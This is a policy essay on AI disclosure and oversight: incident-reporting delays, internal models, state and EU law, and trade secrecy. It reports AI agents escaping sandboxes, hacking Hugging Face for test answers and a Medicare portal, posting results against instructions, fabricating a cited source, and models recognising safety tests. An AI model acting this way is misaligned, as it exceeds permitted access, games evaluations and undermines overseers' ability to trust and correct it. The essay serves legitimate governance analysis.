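Researchers found that COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, was only marginally better than untrained volunteers. Anyone with statistical training could assess its method if the company disclosed it. Frontier models are harder to assess because some can detect that they are being tested, with an accuracy that Rost puts at close to 80%. Suppose a model passes 1,000 safety tests after recognising most of them as tests, and its developer gives a regulator all its evidence, including every transcript, the training logs and the weights.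 This removes the information asymmetry, but neither the regulator nor the developer can tell from the results how the model would behave if it did not detect a test.

Under voluntary commitments, disclosure fails because nobody outside the company has the authority to act on the information. A law could create that authority, no matter how capable the models are. Rost thinks that most of the failures he found are temporary or that better institutions could fix them.

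Rost's evidence for a trend is weak, as he largely acknowledges. He made all 36 ratings himself, using a framework he designed for superintelligent AI, and he describes some of them as borderline. The most capable systems in his sample also tend to have the newest and weakest overseers, so weak institutions could explain the pattern as well as capability does. Without the voluntary commitments, the counts are three, one, three and four, which is no clear trend. He offers his findings as hypotheses for others to test.

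Rost says that a highly capable system that is opaque only for proprietary reasons would count against his account. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment look like an example, because it withheld information partly for commercial reasons. But Rost also says that one arrangement can involve several kinds of opacity, which seems closer to the truth. Frontier developers keep ordinary secrets that they could disclose, and they also face questions that nobody can yet answer.

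A regulator with enough power can order a developer to reveal information it is withholding. If the developer doesn't have the information either, the regulator can require an experiment, restrict the model until someone learns more, or accept the risk. Tran compares this second case with drug regulation, in which officials use clinical trials, phased approval and monitoring after release to manage drugs whose effects they do not fully understand. The comparison is useful but incomplete because an AI model, unlike a drug, may behave differently when it is being tested.

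A developer may also keep its own ignorance secret. Suppose its staff discover that a model recognises most of their safety tests, and the company reports only that the model passed. The company could disclose that these results don't establish how the model would behave outside a test. A regulator that doesn't know about this limitation has no reason to ask for a better experiment.

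## Unreleased models and late-reported incidents

In May 2026 OpenAI celebrated the mathematical ability of a model it had not released. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the same model had apparently already hacked its way onto the internet and posted its benchmark results on the code-sharing site GitHub, against OpenAI's instruction to keep them private. OpenAI disclosed this on 20 July, at least 10 weeks after it happened. The model was a shallow secret because outsiders knew it existed. Its misbehaviour was a deep secret until the disclosure, because outsiders had no reason to ask about GitHub.

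The next day OpenAI announced that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment. They had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, including the answers to the test. The public had no access to the versions involved in either incident.

### Why a regulator cannot simply ask

Kwon and Casper illustrate the circular problem of jurisdiction with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 federal bill. Suppose the bill became law, and a company trained a model with 10²⁶ computing operations and used it only for its own research. The company would arguably have to give the Department of Energy its code, training data and model weights on request. But an official would not know to ask without knowing how much computing power the company had used and what the model was for. The official could demand this information only from a developer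 already known to be covered by the law.

Waiting for an open violation would not help much, because the bill forbids a developer to deploy a model without complying but defines deployment as giving someone access outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a powerful internal model for years, in breach of its duty to take part in the programme. Nobody would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

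State laws have a milder version of the problem. California and New York both expect a large developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. An official who suspects a developer has passed that point would need its usage records to prove it.

Legislators can fix this problem because they created it by making oversight depend on hidden facts. New York's law requires large developers to register with the state's Department of Financial Services before developing or operating a frontier model there, and to renew their registration every two years. Officials then know which companies to question, but not which internal models to ask about.

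A register of models would go further, provided the law specified which models belong on it. Kwon and Casper discuss two possible criteria. A rule could cover any model that does important work for the company or has access to sensitive systems, which fits the risk well but relies on the company's own description. It could instead cover any model that has used more than a set amount of computing power, which is easier to check but might include a harmless model that sorts millions of emails and miss a dangerous one that staff use sparingly. The cruder computing-power rule is probably good enough for a register, because listing a harmless model does little harm and officials could then ask what each model does.

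Companies in some other industries must show regulators what they are doing well before a product reaches the public. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors at nuclear plants who can see monitoring data as it comes in. Drug companies must submit detailed trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before they test a drug on people.

### What developers could report about internal models

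Knowing that a model exists lets an overseer ask about it, but a vague question will get a vague answer. Charnock and colleagues drew up 15 questions for developers to answer, covering the abilities of internal models, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who governs their use. They would start with four questions that they think offer a large benefit at little cost:

- Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and how would it respond to them?
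- Broadly, how do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

The second question matters most to outsiders who do not know what to ask. If a developer said that its internal model was far better at hacking than any model on sale, a regulator could ask for the test results without first having to guess that the model existed. The answer to the fourth helps outsiders judge how far a mistake could spread before anyone noticed it, since a model that alters the training pipeline can affect its successors.

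The other questions have similar purposes. An outsider who knows that an internal model is a variant of a public one can infer what safety training it probably had. A list of forbidden uses shows which dangers the developer has considered. Anthropic disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before allowing wide internal use, so outsiders can ask whether a day was enough.

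Charnock and colleagues want developers to report whenever their internal use changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They prefer a separate report to a section in a system card, because developers publish system cards when they release models, and some internal work never leads to a release. A short report would do if little had changed. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details.

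Reporting could also intensify competition. If a company announced that it had moved much of its computing power to internal AI research, its rivals might feel compelled to do the same. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest publishing only rough or normalised figures, and giving exact ones to regulators, or to outsiders under confidentiality agreements. This is a good way to keep rivals from reacting to the exact figures, but it is less reassuring about governments. An official who learns that the country's leading developer has sped up may want it to go even faster. But secrecy can also encourage racing if rivals, without information, assume that a competitor is further ahead than it is.

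None of the four priority questions is about computing power, so a regulator could begin with them and settle that argument later. Rivals could still learn from the answer about abilities that they had fallen behind, which is a reason to keep its public version brief.

A harder problem is that outsiders may be unable to check the report. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could be used against them if their claims later proved false. That seems optimistic for a model that never leaves the company, because no customer could discover a false claim about it.

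### When outsiders learned of the 2026 incidents

Developers disclosed many of the year's incidents weeks or months late, and some only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Most involved agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. The table gives the main dates for five cases. The Medicare dates, which concern Australia's public health insurance scheme, are in Australian time.

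| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When those affected were told | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents write to a German wiki | Spring | Weeks before the public did | Unclear | 4 September, from outside researchers |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini test | May | Unclear | Unclear | September, when Google confirmed press reports |
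| OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face knew by 16 July and told OpenAI | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for OpenAI's role |

The total delay was about 14 weeks for Medicare, three to four months for the earliest of Anthropic's breaches (depending on the day in April), and three to five months for Google's test. OpenAI identified its own agents nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began and announced their role a day later.

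Some smaller incidents went unreported for longer. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes an October 2025 test in which a model could not find the information it needed, so it uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite it as a source. OpenAI disclosed this in September 2026, about 11 months later. It also disclosed that in April 2026 an agent had put files on the public internet to share them with other agents.

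The date a developer learned of an incident is the most useful one for judging secrecy and the hardest for outsiders to find. A victim can often date a break-in from its own logs, and anyone can look up when a newspaper reported it, but only the developer's records show when its staff found out. Without that date, nobody outside Anthropic or Google can tell how much of the delay came from failing to notice the incident and how much from not reporting it.

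### Failing to notice and choosing not to tell

The Medicare delay can be divided into parts because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct what happened. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from a health institute. It then hacked into a portal that publishes Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public data. The breach happened early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, which probably explains why some reports give the earlier date.

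OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there did not see the message until the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

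The delay therefore had three parts:

- 54 days, at most, before OpenAI noticed the breach
- at least 29 days between OpenAI recording the breach and telling the agency
- 14 days between OpenAI's email and the public announcement

Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* puts the delay at three months. OpenAI could not have reported a breach it hadn't noticed, so up to 54 days of that delay show poor monitoring, not secrecy. For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew and could have told the agency. It may have been checking its findings or working through other incidents from the same review, in which case it was slow but had nothing to hide. Either way, the portal stayed online with a flaw that OpenAI's agent had already exploited and that the portal's owner didn't know about.

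The government was responsible for much of the final 14 days of delay. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about the breach for nine days. Meanwhile, ministerial staff worried that OpenAI would announce it first, and the agency's security chief planned to ask the company not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

The consequences seem to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Government sources thought it unlikely that OpenAI had broken Australian law, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. An assistant minister still said companies should report incidents promptly, fully and to the right people,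 and that OpenAI had not done so.

OpenAI's silence about the German wiki was more clearly a choice. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a software developers' site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after the researchers published. According to Reuters, as relayed in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI officials had known about the episode and decided not to disclose it. The company explained that it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

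A developer has to leave some things out, because overseers could not read a report on every odd thing a model does. But OpenAI made this decision alone, and outsiders could not disagree with it until somebody else found the posts. A simple rule would have settled the matter by requiring developers to report any unauthorised action an agent takes on someone else's system.

Overseers should also avoid punishing developers for looking for past incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it went back over old runs. A company that never did so would have no late reports, and would look better than OpenAI in a table like the one above. This is the problem Shavell identified with a duty to disclose. The deadline for reporting an incident should run from the day the developer learns of it, but developers should also have a separate duty to monitor their agents and keep the logs, so that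 they can't avoid reporting incidents by failing to look for them.

### How long a delay can be justified

A developer that has just discovered its agents in someone else's network has good reasons to stay quiet briefly. It has to stop the agents, cancel any stolen passwords and save the evidence, and an early announcement might get the facts wrong or show other attackers the same way in. These reasons no longer apply once the agents have stopped and their access is closed off. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident a day after identifying its agents, although hundreds of them had taken part, which suggests that this need not take weeks.

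A developer can justify keeping an unpatched security flaw secret from the public until the system's owner fixes it or switches the system off, but never from the owner. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) already sets out how the company reports flaws in other people's software to those who maintain it. The developer has even more reason to report quickly when an agent has broken in, because it knows that the flaw works and that the owner may have damage to look for.

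In the Medicare case, Services Australia took the portal offline five days after OpenAI's email. If OpenAI had written on 13 August and the agency had worked at the same pace, the portal would have been offline by 18 August. That would have removed the unpatched hole as a reason for secrecy 37 days before the public heard about it.

The need to investigate is easier to abuse, because a company can always investigate further. In September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers cases where a model departs from its goals, instructions or safety limits. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including some that affect outsiders, have no fixed timetable. OpenAI said the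 Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

The most serious incidents therefore have no deadline. This is partly reasonable, because a large attack takes longer to understand than a single misplaced file. But a developer can say that an incident has happened before it fully understands it. It could publish a short notice with the date, the type of system affected and when it expects to say more, much as Project Zero announces a software flaw before describing it. Outsiders would then know that a full account was due, even if it came late.

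### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He accuses the company of misleading the public about how safely it develops and tests its models, and of creating a public nuisance by endangering other people's computer systems. No court has ruled on either claim, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

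California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of escaped agents in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. If staff missed the signs, OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, but if they ignored them, the company had information it could have acted on or shared.

Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These self-reported cases are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. He alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says it answered his subpoenas with published material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders.

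OpenAI denies obstructing the attorney general. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Detrow and Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). He also said the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*).

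Both sides could be right about the briefings. A company can meet officials several times and answer their questions without describing incidents the officials have never heard of. That is harder now that Bonta's office knows there were roughly 80 incidents and can ask about each one. Earlier, outsiders could ask only about incidents that a victim, a researcher or OpenAI itself had made public.

The suit also avoids the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe. California's consumer-protection and nuisance laws apply to businesses in general, so Bonta does not have to prove how much computing power OpenAI used to train a model before he can investigate. But he opened his investigation after an attack on a company that could detect it and discuss it publicly. These laws would have been much less useful against a model that quietly altered its successor's training code.

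Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Detrow and Myrow that discovery, the stage of the case at which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Internal messages might show when OpenAI's staff learned of each incident and what they decided to do. If the sides settle before trial, the public may never see these messages.

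## What the law makes developers report, and to whom

California's SB 53 requires AI developers to report critical incidents, but it probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face or the breach of the Medicare portal. An incident is critical under the law only if somebody is hurt, the damage exceeds $1 billion, or a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois have since copied most of SB 53. These three laws and the European Union's AI Act largely determine what outsiders are entitled to learn about frontier AI.

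### Three state laws

SB 53 puts most of its duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each must publish and follow a framework that explains how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, protects unreleased weights and decides whether to use a model extensively inside the company. When a developer releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

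California's Office of Emergency Services receives some information that the public does not. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies, the developer sends it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Only officials who need the summaries may read them. Both the summaries and incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. Legislators gave a sensible reason for the exemption, which is that disclosure might endanger the public or compromise the response to an incident, but they set no end date. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report with anonymised totals, so Californians may learn how many incidents there were but not which companies had them.

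New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after an amendment that the governor signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is close to California's, with a few stricter terms. A developer must describe its practices "in detail", and officials must agree to any schedule other than a quarterly one. The state will also publish a list of registered large developers, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators dropped safeguards in earlier drafts that required outside audits and protected whistleblowers.

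Illinois was the first state to require audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Under SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking.

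The developer has 30 days to publish the auditor's report, with redactions, and send the state a copy. The attorney general can ask for the report but also gets a redacted version. The act's audit provisions give no state body an explicit right to the full version. Suppose a developer has promised to test each model for help with biological weapons before staff use it widely, and the auditor finds that staff used one model for three weeks before the test. The developer could black out the model's name and the length of the delay as trade secrets. The attorney general would then read only that staff had used an unnamed model for some time before it was tested. The attorney general could open an investigation and subpoena the missing details, but might see no reason to.

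The audit is also limited to the part of the act on frameworks, risk summaries, redactions and false statements. Incident reporting is in a separate part, so the auditor has no express duty to check whether the developer reported its incidents.

### Which incidents count

The three states define a critical safety incident the same way. The definition covers harm from a catastrophe, and death or injury caused by losing control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovers the theft of its most dangerous model therefore doesn't have to report it under these provisions until someone is hurt as a result, which could be months later.

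California requires a developer to report a critical incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours of the developer having enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, so if these rules had been in force and had covered the breach, the deadlines would have been 27 August in California and 15 August in New York and Illinois. OpenAI wrote to the Australian agency on 10 September. The reports required by the state rules would have gone to state officials, because none of the incident rules requires a developer to notify the owner of a system its model breaks into.

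All three states count the reporting deadline from when the developer learns of the incident, but none sets a minimum standard for detecting one. Each developer chooses its own detection method and publishes a description of it.

### What Europe requires

The EU's AI Act gives the regulator more information than the American laws do. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must document how it trained and tested the model, and give that documentation to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, on request. It must also publish a summary of the training data and report serious incidents.

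A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, with no redactions except those that national-security law requires. They have to publish summaries only if needed to assess or reduce the risk, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. The code also covers some incidents that the state laws don't cover. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company, even if no one is hurt.

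European developers therefore cannot cite trade secrecy to withhold these documents from the regulator. The act instead requires officials to protect what they receive and to ask only for what they strictly need. American state officials mostly get a summary the developer wrote, and sometimes see little more than the public does.

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules. It can send a developer a formal request for information, which must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and it can fine a developer that refuses or gives a misleading answer. If the answer is insufficient, the office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ultimately restrict or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to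 €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the Illinois maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as New York's.

However, the European duties mostly depend on a developer putting a model on the market, so the AI Office faces a version of the jurisdiction problem that Kwon and Casper describe if a model stays inside the company. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

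The table sets out the main duties under the four laws and the code.

| Item | Recipient | Deadline | Ground for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California and New York; Illinois from 2028) | Public | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws |
| Report on a new model (all three states) | Public | By release | Same as for the framework |
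| Summary of risk from internal use (all three states) | State officials | Every three months, or another schedule | The law asks only for a summary; the public has no access |
| Critical incident (California) | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in danger | The public has no access |
| Critical incident (New York, Illinois) | State officials | 72 hours; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in danger | The public has no access |
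| Audit evidence (Illinois) | Auditor | Yearly from 2028 | None for material the auditor reasonably needs, but the developer can restrict copying and notes |
| Audit report (Illinois) | Public and state officials | 30 days after the developer receives it | Same as for the framework |
| Technical documentation (EU) | AI Office | On request | None for trade secrets; officials must keep them confidential |
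| Framework and model report (EU code) | AI Office; sometimes a summary for the public | Framework within five business days of adoption; model report normally by release | National-security law; the public summary may also omit commercial and security details |
| Serious incident (EU code) | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Officials must keep trade secrets confidential |

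### What employees may report

Whistleblower laws matter most for deep secrets, which officials do not know to ask about. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or from using contracts to prevent such reports. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to fix the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee monthly on their response, and share reports with directors every quarter, withholding each report from any director accused in it.

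If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This demanding standard helps an employee who would otherwise have to prove what her managers were thinking.

The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who builds training software and notices that a model is disabling its monitoring may not qualify. She can still use California's general whistleblower law if she reasonably believes that the company has broken the law, including SB 53, but that law would not protect her for reporting a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 also does not protect anyone who goes to a newspaper. The employees who signed the 2024 open letter wanted that protection for cases where there was no adequate confidential channel.

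Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois has confidential channels and protection for employees as well. In Europe, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It can protect an employee who goes public if she first reported the breach to the authorities and they did not act appropriately in time, or if she has good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger.

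### Whether Congress will override the states

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding any of these state rules. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that federal rules already override some of them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, objects that neither the president nor the commission can override state laws without Congress.

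The most relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. An earlier draft proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53 and its successors. In November Trahan published an outline that would make the bill a "floor", letting states keep rules more protective than the federal ones. The full text had not appeared by the end of that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

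If the federal bill required weaker audits than Illinois does, a federal floor would let Illinois keep its own rule, but someone would have to decide which rule was more protective. For example, a federal law might require audits only every two years but let officials read them unredacted, while Illinois requires a redacted audit every year.

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that companies need one national standard because conflicting state rules are expensive, especially for small firms. His association estimates that overriding state laws would gain the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue that it expects from faster adoption of AI. The cost to small firms is a weak argument against these three laws, which place most of their duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. Doug Fiefia, a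 Republican legislator in Utah, objected to the three-year ban at a panel with Schruers, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

In PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, state governors suggested that Washington handle national risks and that the states govern how people use AI in areas they already oversee. That could still leave catastrophic risk, the subject of all three laws, to the federal government. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which makes a ban on state AI laws without a federal minimum standard less likely. However, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) caution in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is not yet clear what the new majority will do about AI.

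### Who decides what is a trade secret

All three state laws let a developer redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because others do not know it and that its owner takes steps to protect. The Lawfare article *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) explains that, besides weights and algorithms, trade secrets may include research ideas, the amount of computing power a company uses, and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a developer has achieved a certain capability could qualify.

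The developer decides what to redact, and its decision is usually final. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires it to describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret, but no official has to check the justification. The attorney general could sue over a redaction that was not "necessary", but would first have to suspect a problem from the redacted version. The developer must also keep the original text for five years, which at least preserves the evidence for a subpoena.

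Hattingh complains that companies will claim trade secrecy too broadly, because a redaction stands unless someone challenges it. He also complains that the state laws don't let the public's interest in knowing override a valid trade secret, which would be a problem even if a company were scrupulously honest. Suppose a developer invents an inexpensive way to test whether a model is hiding its abilities, and a rival could copy it from a single sentence. The developer can lawfully redact the whole test, and readers of its framework will then be unable to judge whether the developer tests for hidden abilities properly.

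He therefore proposes that the law stop developers from using trade secrecy to withhold information the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks and how developers manage them. Developers would also have to submit each redaction to the attorney general, who could contest it after hearing the company's case and considering other ways to disclose the same facts.

Hattingh wrote about draft bills two weeks before SB 53 became law. The New York draft he describes let the attorney general ask for an unredacted framework, but the redaction clause in the amended act includes no such right. Illinois kept its auditor, who can see the unredacted text and check whether redactions comply with the act. Hattingh doubts that an auditor chosen by the developer will have the interest or expertise to argue about trade secrets, and the auditor cannot overrule the developer.

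Developers have defended trade secrecy mostly in general terms. When Google agreed to sign the European code in July 2025, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that requirements that expose trade secrets could chill the development of models in Europe. Schruers has focused on conflicting state rules rather than trade secrecy. A developer could also argue that Hattingh's exception might backfire, because if anything important in a framework can become public, it is safest to write a vague one. Hattingh accepts that developers would keep considerable freedom over what they write.

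This reply is somewhat persuasive against mandatory publication, and it would be a good reason to specify the required contents more precisely. It is very weak against review by an official who keeps the secret, because the rival never sees it. Review seems easier to defend than Hattingh's other proposal, the public-interest exception, although he considers the exception more important.

### What Monsanto can still claim

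Hattingh puts the exception first partly because of the US Constitution, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without payment. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it gave to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. Congress later allowed the EPA to publish much of that data and to use it when considering rivals' products.

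The Court asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data, which depended on the date. Between 1972 and 1978 the law explicitly guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data submitted before 1972, when there was no such guarantee, or after 1978, when it knew the agency might publish the data and submitted it anyway in return for permission to sell pesticides.

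The Court set aside a lower court's order blocking the law, although Hattingh writes that it struck down part of the law. Monsanto's remedy was to seek compensation. A legislature may therefore be able to publish old secrets if it compensates their owners.

The date a legislature creates a public-interest exception could matter a great deal for AI. Suppose a developer devises its cheap test in 2026 and redacts it under SB 53, and in 2029 California orders the company to publish it. The developer could argue that it invested in the test while the law let it keep the test secret. California would answer that the law allowed redaction but didn't promise permanent secrecy. Hattingh warns that some courts have been generous to companies on this point. In 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law on publishing cigarette ingredients, although nobody had explicitly promised the tobacco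 companies secrecy. The developer would have a much weaker claim for a test it devised after 2029.

The Monsanto bargain also depended on the company receiving a special benefit from the government. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Court said that being allowed to sell ordinary produce was not such a benefit. AI developers do not need a federal licence to sell a model, so a state may find it harder to present disclosure as something given in exchange for access to the market. Legislators could offer some other benefit, such as limited protection from lawsuits. Hattingh cites a proposed federal law that would do this, and would let a developer who accepts redact only trade secrets "unrelated to the safety" of the product.

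### How chemicals law treats safety studies

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a manufacturer generally cannot keep a health and safety study confidential once the chemical is on sale, but it may withhold the parts that reveal how it makes the chemical or the proportions in a mixture. A rival can read that a solvent damaged rats' livers without learning how to make it.

For decades, chemical companies claimed confidentiality almost by habit. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 95% of notices for new chemicals contained some information the company called confidential. Congress added stronger checks in 2016. Manufacturers now have to justify most claims when they make them, and the EPA must review a large share, including at least a quarter of claims that do not concern a chemical's identity. Protection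 normally expires after ten years unless the company justifies it again. The agency must disclose even a valid secret when necessary to protect people from an unreasonable risk. Another federal law, on hazardous chemicals stored near communities, lets the public petition for a review of a secrecy claim.

A similar AI law would let a developer hide its training methods, but not test results such as a model concealing its failures in 6 of 200 runs. The developer would have to justify its redactions to an official and renew them before they expired. Transcripts that could help someone build a weapon would need separate protection on public safety grounds, because trade secrecy is the wrong reason to withhold them.

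The comparison isn't exact, because chemical companies often use well-known standard tests, whereas an AI developer may regard the test itself as a valuable invention. A study of how a new training method affects safety could also be hard to publish without describing the method. But the EPA has to separate studies from recipes in chemistry too, and Congress has kept the rule despite the difficult cases.

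In a similar European precedent, the EU's General Court in 2019 annulled the European Food Safety Authority's refusal to release parts of studies on whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. The court relied on a rule that favours disclosure of information about emissions into the environment. EU institutions can also release other commercially sensitive documents if there is an overriding public interest, the sort of exception Hattingh wants American states to adopt.

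### When the government keeps the rules secret

Federal officials learn about some frontier models through voluntary agreements with developers. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had testing agreements with five developers by May 2026. The White House was then considering having officials examine new models before release, possibly under the supervision of the National Security Agency and other security officials. Their review would not necessarily have stopped a release, and Hatheway objected that examining a model without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

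On 4 August Axios reported that the White House would not publish its updated framework for voluntary testing. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a Homeland Security News Wire article by Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, lists what the public would not learn: which companies the framework covers, who evaluates their models, which "trusted partners" get early access, what criteria the evaluators apply, the results, and the reasoning behind them.

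The government has good reasons to classify some of this. A test of whether a model can break into a power station may describe real weaknesses in power stations. Officials may have chosen a test because of what spies have learned about another country's plans, and publishing the test could expose the source. As with any held-out test, the questions also have to stay hidden from developers. Londoño accepts that the government should withhold details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

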